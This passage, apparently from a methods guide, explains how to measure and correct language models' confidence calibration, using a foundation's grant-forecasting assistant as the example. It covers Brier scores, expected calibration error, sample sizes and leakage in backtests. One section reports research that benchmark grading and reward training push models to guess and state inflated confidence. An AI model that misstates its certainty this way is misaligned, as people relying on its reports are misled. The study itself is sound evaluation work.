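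These claims leave out part of what the reviewer meant. The first claim is false if the team vaccinates 29 volunteers, or if it vaccinates 300 a month late. Asking about 10, 30 and 100 volunteers makes the threshold less arbitrary, but other researchers could still learn a better way to deliver vaccines from a project that missed every milestone. The question to the three researchers keeps more of the original meaning, but it relies on opinion again. An 80% chance of the trial and a 30% chance of the antibodies also don't combine into a probability that the research is promising, so the panel still has to decide how much each result matters.

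### Choosing which questions to ask

The test questions should come from the same pool as the questions the panel will put to the assistant. Suppose 340 of the 400 proposals are ordinary and 60 are very ambitious. The programme officer could draw 30 at random from each group and write the same four claims for every proposal drawn. Ordinary proposals would then make up half of her sample but 85% of the assistant's real work, so she would give them 85% of the weight in the overall score.

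An evaluator who picks questions by convenience can find overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, but most were underconfident on science trivia. In one set, the models predicted the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and gave the chance that the prediction would be close. The researchers could calculate the true chance from official life tables. The models put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 81%, when it was 92%.

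A test with twice as many 20-year questions as one-year questions would therefore show average confidence almost equal to average accuracy, even though the models' confidence was far from their accuracy on both kinds. Their confidence changed with difficulty, but less than their accuracy did. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. If the same holds for the foundation's assistant, it will be most overconfident about the ambitious proposals, and a simple random sample of 60 would contain only about nine of those.

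### Numbers, token probabilities and repeated samples

The simplest way to get a confidence is to ask for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks the model for its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains what 100, 50 and 25 mean. This works with any model and costs almost nothing. It measures the confidence the model states, which may differ from any uncertainty inside the model. The numbers are also coarse. Among the ordinary chat models that Michael and colleagues tested, 91% of stated confidences were multiples of five, compared with 61% among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

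A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An evaluator can read off the probability of the token "A" in a multiple-choice question, or ask the model whether an answer is true and read off the probability of "True". This takes little work when the supplier reveals the probabilities, but many suppliers don't. Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of confidence because they measure how likely the model is to produce a particular continuation. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is close to certain, however poor the reasoning was. In open-ended answers, the probability may be split between two wordings of the same answer.

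Evaluators can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This needs no special access, but twenty samples take twenty times as much computation as one. Agreement measures consistency, which is a poor guide to confidence, especially for yes-or-no forecasts. An assistant that puts a project's chance of success at 60% may answer "yes" all twenty times, and an evaluator who counts answers would record 100%. Evaluators do better to ask for a probability each time and record both the average and the spread.

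In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models had to match three students' handwritten answers about happiness to the writers' ages and genders. In 42 sessions, DeepSeek V4 assigned the 17-year-old's text to a 28-year-old woman 25 times, to a 45-year-old man 13 times and to the right person four times. If confidence were measured by how often the model repeated an answer across sessions, its most common answer, which was wrong, would get 60%. That is lower than the 88% confidence the model stated on average across the three texts.

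A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely, and which is higher varies between studies. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models medical questions with the correct option removed. The small open model Mistral-7B stated 99.8% confidence on average, while its token probabilities averaged 66%. For GPT-4o, the two figures were 86% and 88%. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher. But their models had reasoned in writing first, which raises token probabilities, whereas removing the correct option may leave no option with a high probability.

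The studies also differ about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are more accurate. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities did better when Xia and colleagues asked for short answers without explanation. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the area under the curve was 0.84 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.66 for stated confidence. Evaluators with access to token probabilities should therefore record them for short, direct answers and distrust them when the answer follows written reasoning.

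### Verbal phrases

Many readers would rather see "likely" than 70%. American intelligence analysts had trouble with such words for decades, because readers gave them different meanings. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, ties them to ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
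| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence, since "high confidence" describes how well supported a judgement is, not how probable the event is. The foundation could put the table in the assistant's prompt and give the panel a copy, but the ranges are wide for its purpose. If the assistant calls 150 proposals "likely", the panel cannot use that label to pick 80 of them, and "almost no chance" covers breakthrough rates of both 1% and 2%. Scores also depend on the probability the evaluator assigns to each phrase. If a "likely" claim turns out false, the Brier score is 0.30 when "likely" means 55% and 0.64 when it means 80%.

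Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a distribution, a curve that shows how much weight each probability gets, instead of a single number. They fit the curves to a survey of how radiologists understand the phrases. Their illustrative curve for "maybe" is centred on 50%, with half its weight between about 33% and 67%. When they calculate calibration, a report that says "maybe" therefore counts partly towards several levels of confidence.

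The method was applied to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one Boston hospital, with the more detailed CT scan as the reference answer. Conditions were present more often than radiologists' low-confidence phrases suggested, and less often than their high-confidence phrases suggested. To correct this, radiologists were given advice about wording, such as replacing a certain share of "likely" with "maybe", which is easier to follow than a formula. However, the curves come from radiologists, so the foundation would need to survey its own panel.

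### How well stated confidence works

In ConfidenceBench, 15 models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. Fifty were spatial puzzles, fifty were calculations, fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known text, and fifty concerned facts that a model should have no means of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence can expect to score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

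Lee's results are much less encouraging. Three of the six models matched texts to writers no better than chance while stating average confidence of 73% to 88%. Across versions of the task, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from −0.27 to +0.12, and only Claude Fable 5's was significantly above zero. These figures come from more than a thousand sessions, but all of them used the same three short texts, which Lee chose because one writer is a teenager whose formal style suggests someone older. The results show that a model can be confidently wrong when an obvious cue misleads it, but three texts are too few to show how often that happens.

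The range of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A model can do well on ConfidenceBench by giving high confidence on calculations, which most models get right, and low confidence on questions about a kiosk, where it can only guess. The questions in Lee's test are all of one kind.

This explanation fits the findings of Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. Before 20 models attempted questions from six benchmarks, they had to say yes or no to whether they could answer them. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models disagreed, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better, and that small advantage vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. A yes or no before the attempt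 is a cruder measure than a percentage given with an answer, so the result may not carry over fully to ConfidenceBench. A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that the problem is possible there too, because an estimator that was given each question's difficulty and ignored the answer reached an area under the curve of 0.83.

The foundation's panel mostly has to choose between similar proposals, so the programme officer should score the assistant within groups of similar proposals as well as across all of them. An assistant may score well overall only because it can tell ordinary projects from ambitious ones, which the panel can do without help.

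### Rewording and missing information

Xia and colleagues compared ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, most of them now old. When they changed the instructions slightly, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence varied by only one or two points on two of their question sets. This stability is not very useful, because stated confidence also changed little when a model gave a different answer to the same question. It moved by only about three to seven points more than it did between answers with the same meaning. The difference was 18 to 25 points when the researchers read off the probability of "True" instead.

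Larger changes in wording can alter the answer itself. In Lee's study, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of texts correctly without context, but only 69% when the prompt labeled them as coming from a community-college biology exam. A neutral label, "a written survey", did not lower accuracy.

The clinical study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested changes in both wording and content, using five models and 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Warnings that the case might be incomplete lowered average confidence by only one to four points. The researchers interpret this as the models failing to take uncertainty into account. But they had removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so it is not obvious that confidence should have fallen much.

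They also replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which the models chose in only 16% to 38% of cases. The new option was a poor fit, because the description of the patient was complete. A doctor who knew the right answer would say that the list was faulty, not that the information was insufficient. Mistral-7B's result is still alarming, because it stayed almost 100% confident. OpenAI's GPT-5 rarely chose the new option, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, so its confidence still gave a warning. (The figures for LLaMA-3, the fifth model, need checking, since its share of confidently wrong answers is higher than its share of wrong ones.) To find out how the assistant handles missing information, the foundation should delete facts, such as the pilot data, from real proposals and see whether the confidence moves towards the base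 rate.

### Why confidence runs too high

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect 70 points if it guesses, but only 60 if it admits ignorance. Developers who tune their models to such scores will end up with models that guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model could expect only 40. This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains high stated percentages less directly, since these benchmarks do not grade the percentages.

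Training may inflate the percentages too. Developers adjust models with rewards, some of which depend on human ratings, and Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer answers that sound sure. Lee cites Xie, Liu and Yao, who found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while several reward-based methods produce overconfidence. But rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because developers also use them heavily to train reasoning models. On the lifespan questions, those models stated 53.5% on average when the true figure was 54.2%, while chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%. Writing out the reasoning may partly offset the effect of the rewards. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with brief reasoning to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at the highest setting.

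Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small models with three billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence. For wrong answers with high ratings, the researchers substituted the correct answer and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used the cases where the rating then fell sharply to trace which internal components had pushed it up. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect, and largely the same ones appeared across three sets of questions.

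Adjusting these components reduced the calibration error of one model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.57 to 0.02 on questions about obscure facts. The adjusted model's Brier score was 0.161. A model that was right a fifth of the time and gave every answer 20% would score about the same, so the improvement may come more from lowering confidence overall than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. A check on a seven-billion-parameter model found a similar group of components, but the assistants a foundation would buy are far larger.

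### A protocol for the foundation

1. **Fix the prompt.** The programme officer settles the wording, the model version and its settings before she sees any results. The prompt asks for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines any phrases that the panel will see.

2. **Use several wordings.** She writes three versions of the request that mean the same. For some claims, she also supplies a different answer and asks how likely that one is to be correct, since a confidence that ignores the answer would pass the rewording test.

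3. **Repeat each request.** Five runs of each wording give 15 numbers per claim. If they vary more between wordings than between runs of one wording, the prompt is affecting the forecast. For 60 proposals with four claims each, this takes 3,600 requests.

4. **Log everything.** The log holds each prompt, answer and number, the written reasoning if the supplier shows it, and token probabilities where they exist. The reasoning can be worth more than the verdict. On three of six benchmarks, a simple statistical model that Moran and Whiting fitted to surface features of the reasoning predicted success better than the models' own yes or no.

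5. **Count abstentions, with the reason for each.** Michael and colleagues left out unreadable and hedged responses and kept only the questions that every model had answered, which cut their logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the lost puzzles were harder than average, the remaining ones understate overconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead gave each refusal a random answer with 25% confidence. That keeps every question in the test, but a model that refused all 200 could expect 0.1875 and would beat five of the 15 models. Many of the refusals also had nothing to do with uncertainty, because the models were declining to reproduce copyrighted text. The programme officer should therefore report the abstention rate next to the score, and calculate the score both with the abstentions and without them.

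## Measuring calibration when the answers are known

Once some of the logged claims have resolved, the programme officer can compare the assistant's confidence with what happened. She should leave out void claims and any whose outcome people still dispute, because a wrong reference answer looks the same in the data as a wrong forecast. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) avoids disputed answers by testing more than 50 models on generated tasks that each have exactly one correct text. On those tasks, step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Michael and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated than chat models on lifespan questions. A model may therefore gain in calibration and lose in discrimination, so she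 needs to measure both. Her results will describe only projects that the foundation funded, since the others have no outcomes.

### A reliability diagram

Suppose 200 claims have resolved, and the assistant gave each of them one of five confidences.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Came true | Observed rate | 95% range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0–23% |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 16–44% |
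| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35–65% |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 58–82% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 81–99% |

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated assistant's points lie close to the diagonal. The 90% group's point is 15 percentage points below the diagonal, which means the assistant is overconfident at that level. The last column shows the range where the observed rate would fall 95% of the time if the assistant were calibrated. Only the 90% group is outside its range, so chance could explain any one of the other gaps.

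The protocol averages 15 numbers per claim, so most claims will have a confidence that no other claim shares, such as 71.3%. Evaluators usually sort these numbers into bins, for example from 70% to 80%, and the resulting diagram can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams.

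They recommend using isotonic regression to set the bins from the data. This sorts the claims by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the claims in the higher-confidence group came true less often. If 20 claims at 60% came true half the time and 20 claims at 70% came true 40% of the time, they merge into one group of 40 with a rate of 45%. The merging stops when the observed rate never falls as confidence rises. In Niamey, this put all of a leading weather model's forecasts between 40% and 81% into a single group, in which it rained on 48% of the days. An evaluator with many distinct confidences should generally prefer this diagram to a binned one. However, it assumes that higher confidence never goes with a lower chance of being right, so it would hide any real cases where it does.

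### Splitting the Brier score

The same table shows where the assistant's Brier score comes from. Let p be the stated confidence in a group, o the observed rate, n the number of claims in the group, N the total number of claims and r the base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ(n/N)(p − o)² − Σ(n/N)(o − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is calibration error, and lower is better. The second is discrimination, which is large when the groups' observed rates lie far from the base rate. The third depends only on how often the claims came true. In the example, 100 of the 200 claims did, so the score is

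0.009 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.222.

Someone who gave every claim 50% would have scored 0.250. The assistant's discrimination improves on that score by 0.037, and its miscalibration worsens it by 0.009. The formula is exact when every claim in a bin has the same confidence, but only approximate when the confidences differ. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an exact version for that case, based on isotonic regression.

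Their version shows that a poor total score can hide useful information in the rain forecasts for Niamey. The weather model scored 0.266, worse than always stating the base rate (0.244) or using a forecast based on historical averages (0.234). But its discrimination was 0.044, better than the 0.032 for the historical averages. Its poor total came from a calibration error of 0.066, without which it would have scored 0.200. That figure is optimistic because the correction comes from the same 86 days, but it is a good reason to try recalibrating a system before rejecting it.

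The base-rate term can distort an average Brier score when questions have different base rates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good on the other questions, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, averages about 0.10 and looks better, since lower scores are better. If the foundation cares most about breakthroughs, it should score them separately. The paper also recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together, since each can mislead on its own.

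### Expected calibration error and its bias

The most common summary of a reliability diagram is expected calibration error, or ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and observed rate, weighted by the number of claims:

ECE = Σ(n/N)|p − o|.

In the example, it is (20 × 10 + 40 × 5 + 40 × 0 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 15) ÷ 200, or 8 points.

The 8 points may overstate the assistant's miscalibration, because chance alone produces some error. If a calibrated assistant gives 80% to each of 20 claims, 16 should be true on average, but the actual number will often be 14 or 18. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel out, and the average gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that are true is about 7 points. It falls to about 3 points with 100 claims and 1.4 points with 500. For the five groups in the table, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an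 average ECE of about 5 points.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times. With 200 cases in the usual 15 equal-width bins, ECE was consistently large. So if two evaluators test the same system, one on 200 cases and the other on 2,000, the one with 200 will tend to report worse calibration.

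### Corrections and when to use them

The simplest remedy is to estimate how much error chance would produce and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does this for both ECE and the squared version of calibration error. For the squared version, the amount to subtract in each group is o(1 − o)/(n − 1). In the example, this reduces the calibration term from 0.0090 to 0.0037, and the typical gap from about 9.5 points to about 6. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a corrected estimate can be slightly below zero. The evaluator should read such an estimate as no detectable error.

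Roelofs and colleagues found that this correction worked best for models that were close to calibrated. For clearly miscalibrated ones, they prefer a method that starts with two bins holding equal numbers of cases and adds bins as long as the observed rates keep rising from one bin to the next. They tested both standard ECE and the rising-bins method as ways to choose a recalibration method for ten image-recognition models. Using standard ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for three of the models, compared with seven for the rising-bins method. Bins with equal numbers of cases also gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

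Binned ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. Suppose an assistant gives exactly 50% to a hundred claims and half of them are true, so the ECE is zero. If it instead gives 50.1% to the true claims and 49.9% to the false ones, and a bin ends at 50%, the ECE becomes 49.9 points. Błasiok and Nakkiran's *Smooth ECE* (2023) replaces the bins with a weighted average in which claims with similar confidence count most. Their free software chooses the width of the averaging automatically and adds an error range. The method suits confidences that take many values, such as token probabilities, and repeated comparisons between versions of a system. Evaluators who want figures comparable with older binned results can fix the width, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) did at 0.05. If an assistant uses only a few round numbers, grouping the claims by those numbers is enough.

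The programme officer needs a significance test to find out whether there is any miscalibration at all. When there are only a few distinct confidences, she can use a chi-squared test, which divides each group's squared gap by the variance expected from chance and adds up the results. The total for the table is 15.6, of which the 90% group contributes 10. If the claims were independent, a calibrated assistant would reach that total less than 1% of the time. For continuous confidences, *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) computes a bias-corrected error at several bin widths and compares each with what a calibrated model would produce. It also proves that no test on finite data can reliably detect miscalibration that changes too abruptly from one confidence to the next.

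Passing a calibration test is weak evidence of calibration if the sample is small. Reporting a confidence interval for the calibration error also helps. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives one for the squared version of expected calibration error.

### How many cases a test needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how many cases would reveal an error of a given size. Suppose the assistant claims a probability p and the true rate is t. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference when the number of independent cases is about

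[1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(t(1 − t))]² ÷ (p − t)².

| Claimed | True | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 70% | 60% | 172 |
| 70% | 65% | 676 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |

These counts are for cases at a single confidence level, so 86 claims spread over all levels would not be enough for the first row. Halving the error from 10 points to 5 requires roughly four times as many cases. The last row is discouraging for a foundation interested in breakthroughs, because funding 980 projects at 80 grants a year would take more than twelve years, and she would then have to wait for the results. Even 980 projects would produce only about 10 breakthroughs at a rate of 1% and 20 at a rate of 2%.

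By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent cases, its rate is probably below 3/n. No breakthroughs in 300 projects would suggest a rate below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% there is a 5% chance of seeing none. A single year of 80 projects without a breakthrough only rules out rates above about 4%.

Researchers can easily underestimate how many questions they need. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether human forecasters had picked up language models' biases. With 179 questions, it had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it observed. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would raise this to 80%, but its own figures imply about 1,300 if the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as it normally does.

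### Correlated questions

All of these calculations assume independent cases, and claims about the same project rarely are. If a team loses its chief scientist, it may miss all four of its milestones. When claims come in sets of m and any two outcomes in a set have a correlation of c, N claims are worth roughly

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. Thirty projects that depend on one new way of delivering vaccines, with a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, carry about as much information as two unrelated projects.

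This could change the conclusion about the foundation's assistant. Suppose the 200 claims include four about each of 50 projects, and the assistant gave the same confidence to all four claims about a project. If the correlation within each project is 0.5, the 200 claims provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. A calibrated assistant would then show an average ECE of about 8 points, which is what she observed. The chance of a chi-squared result at least as large as hers rises from less than 1% to about 29%, so she no longer has good evidence of miscalibration.

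Public benchmarks also contain related questions, and treating these as independent can make the standard error too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. After he allowed for questions that shared a passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. On a third test, it increased by only 10%, so evaluators have to measure the effect for each test. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this.

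Another solution is to resample whole groups of related questions. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) scored forecasts on 162 answers at a time, but the questions belonged to only nine families. It calculated error ranges by resampling the families 2,000 times, keeping each family's translations and repeats together. The foundation could do the same with projects, although error ranges based on as few as nine groups are unreliable.

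Repeated runs do not add cases either. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) collected five forecasts for each of 965 questions, giving 4,825 forecasts but only 965 outcomes. Taking the median of the five slightly improved the Brier score of a model trained to optimise it, from 0.166 to 0.161. Combining the foundation's 15 numbers per claim can likewise reduce random variation in the forecast, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few projects.

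She can get more out of a small sample when she compares two assistants, provided both answer the same questions. Subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the variation in difficulty, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models this way on resolved prediction-market questions. If the two assistants' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller puts the saving at a third in his own example, but his formula gives a half.)

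### Recalibration

If the assistant is consistently overconfident, the foundation can correct its numbers with a rule fitted on resolved claims. The three most common rules differ in flexibility. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by one number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 90% into 75%. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, rescales the log-odds and adds a constant, so it can also correct probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Isotonic fitting uses the merging procedure from the reliability diagram and replaces each confidence with the observed rate in its group.

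These are the best fits to the 200 claims, treated as independent:

| Stated | Temperature (1.66) | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 17% | 20% |
| 30% | 38% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| 90% | 79% | 77% | 75% |

Temperature scaling pulls every forecast towards 50%, so it moves the 30% forecasts in the wrong direction. The isotonic fit matches the observed rates perfectly, but some of those rates are accidents of a small sample, so the match may not hold for new claims. With a few dozen resolved claims, temperature scaling is the safest choice. Logistic fitting needs somewhat more data, and isotonic fitting usually needs hundreds of cases. She should split the claims by project, fitting the rule on some projects and scoring it on the others.

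Temperature scaling and an ordinary logistic fit leave the ranking unchanged. A panel that funds the 80 proposals with the highest confidence would therefore choose the same ones before and after recalibration. Recalibration matters when the panel uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether a 60% chance of success justifies the cost of a project.

A correction fitted on easy questions can make probabilities less accurate on hard ones. On the lifespan questions that Michael and colleagues used, adding enough to the log-odds to turn the models' 81% for the 20-year range into the true 92% would also turn their 34% for the one-year range into 58%. The true chance was 10%, so the correction would double the error. The foundation faces this risk if it fits a correction on quick milestones, such as enrolling a first patient, and applies it to whether a vaccine will work. The earlier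 medical systems showed that different base rates also cause problems, but here the relation between confidence and accuracy has itself changed.

### Agreement in place of answers

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate confidence without any known answers. They ask a model each question twice and record only whether the two answers agree. They then fit an isotonic curve that predicts agreement from the token probabilities of the first answer. For new questions, the model answers once, and the curve converts that answer's token probabilities into a confidence.

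The tests covered nine models and five sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The average ECE was 0.197 for the raw token probabilities and 0.069 after the fit. A related method that used the correct answers reached 0.051. Agreement therefore gave most of the benefit of real answers at a much lower cost, although discrimination did not improve.

The method fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the model gives one wrong answer 95% of the time, two samples will usually agree, and the fitted confidence will be high. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this, and their mathematical guarantee covers only how well the confidence predicts agreement. Their results suggest the problem depends on the subject. When they measured agreement directly with 100 samples per question, the ECE in mathematics was 0.037, about the same as when they used correct answers. On general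 knowledge it was 0.144, compared with 0.064 using correct answers. A plausible reason is that arithmetic slips vary between attempts, while factual errors tend to recur.

A change of subject can also undo the gain. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the curve on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, the average ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the raw probabilities. The fitted curve still helped in transfers between languages and between sets of general-knowledge questions. A version that first learned a new score from the model's internal state did better, with an ECE of 0.095 in mathematics.

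For the foundation, agreement is most useful for factual claims, such as whether an earlier trial of the vaccine reported side effects. It is a poor substitute for outcomes in forecasting because a consistent answer can still be uncertain.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A reliability diagram can look perfect even when the assistant makes serious errors. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 70% to 100 claims about ordinary projects and 100 about very ambitious ones. If 85 of the ordinary claims and 55 of the ambitious ones come true, the total is 140 out of 200, or exactly 70%, so the ECE is zero. But the assistant is underconfident by 15 points about the ordinary claims and overconfident by 15 points about the ambitious ones. A panel that trusts the 70% will fund too many ambitious projects.

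A larger sample or a better overall estimate of ECE would not reveal this problem, and recalibration cannot fix it while one rule covers both groups. The programme officer has to draw a separate diagram for each kind of project and, if the errors are large, fit separate rules. The review of calibration metrics describes measures designed for this problem, including partitioned calibration error, which divides the cases into groups before measuring the gaps.

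Each group needs enough cases. Detecting the 15-point errors in the example takes about 64 ordinary claims and 78 ambitious ones, if all are independent and the assistant gives each a probability of 70%. The number of possible groups grows quickly once she considers subject, country, team size and length of project. If she tests 20 groups at the 5% level, she can expect one false alarm even when the assistant is calibrated in all of them. She should choose a few groups before she sees the results, starting with those where an error would change which proposals the panel funds.

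## Testing on forecasts that resolve, and what carries over to those that do not

A separate diagram for each kind of project requires more resolved claims than the foundation will collect in its first few years. To get more, the programme officer can wait, test the assistant on projects that have already finished, or test it in a simulated world where outcomes are known immediately. She then has to decide how much of the result applies to rejected proposals and ten-year outcomes.

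### Live forecasts, backtests and simulated worlds

A live test collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that models cannot have learned the answers in training, because the events have not happened yet. But a new system does not appear on the main leaderboard until 50 days after it enters, and the foundation would need a year to score its one-year milestones, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model.

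In a backtest, a system forecasts events that have already happened, while the evaluators try to keep later information from it. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had answers by December. For each question, they stored about 10,000 web pages so that AI agents could do research without reaching anything newer. The researchers could then rerun any forecast repeatedly, and they report that the test can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

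Testing forecasts in simulated worlds avoids the wait for outcomes and the risk that a system already knows them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used the strategy game Freeciv. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what would be true 30 to 210 turns later, and the researchers scored the forecasts against how the game continued. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions came from only 11 game worlds, so they provide far less independent evidence than 4,655 unrelated questions would. Freeciv is also much simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules.

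### Leakage

The choice of questions can leak information about outcomes into a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 could include it because the answer was known to be no. But a forecaster who knew the test was taking place in 2025 could rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

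The foundation could easily make this mistake by backtesting the assistant on whether past projects will lead to a licensed vaccine by 2035. In 2026, the projects with a definite answer are mostly those that have already succeeded, so an assistant that always says yes would score very well. The programme officer should use only claims whose deadlines have passed.

Questions written from old news stories contain other clues to their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, *Pitfalls* found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

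Search engines leak even more. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters that evaluators use to block newer pages. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. A page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Leaks occurred, for example, because publishers had updated old articles or because pages displayed links to newer stories.

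The open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with only leak-free pages. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the leaks made a nearly useless forecaster look excellent. The difference of 0.14 is about four times the gap between the best and worst of the four leading agents that Liptay and colleagues compared. The two studies used different questions, but a backtest with an ordinary date filter clearly could rank systems by how much leaked information they found.

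Removing pages that mention later events does not fully solve the problem, because today's search engines still rank the old pages. *Pitfalls* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A frozen collection of pages is safer if its creators gathered it before the outcomes were known.

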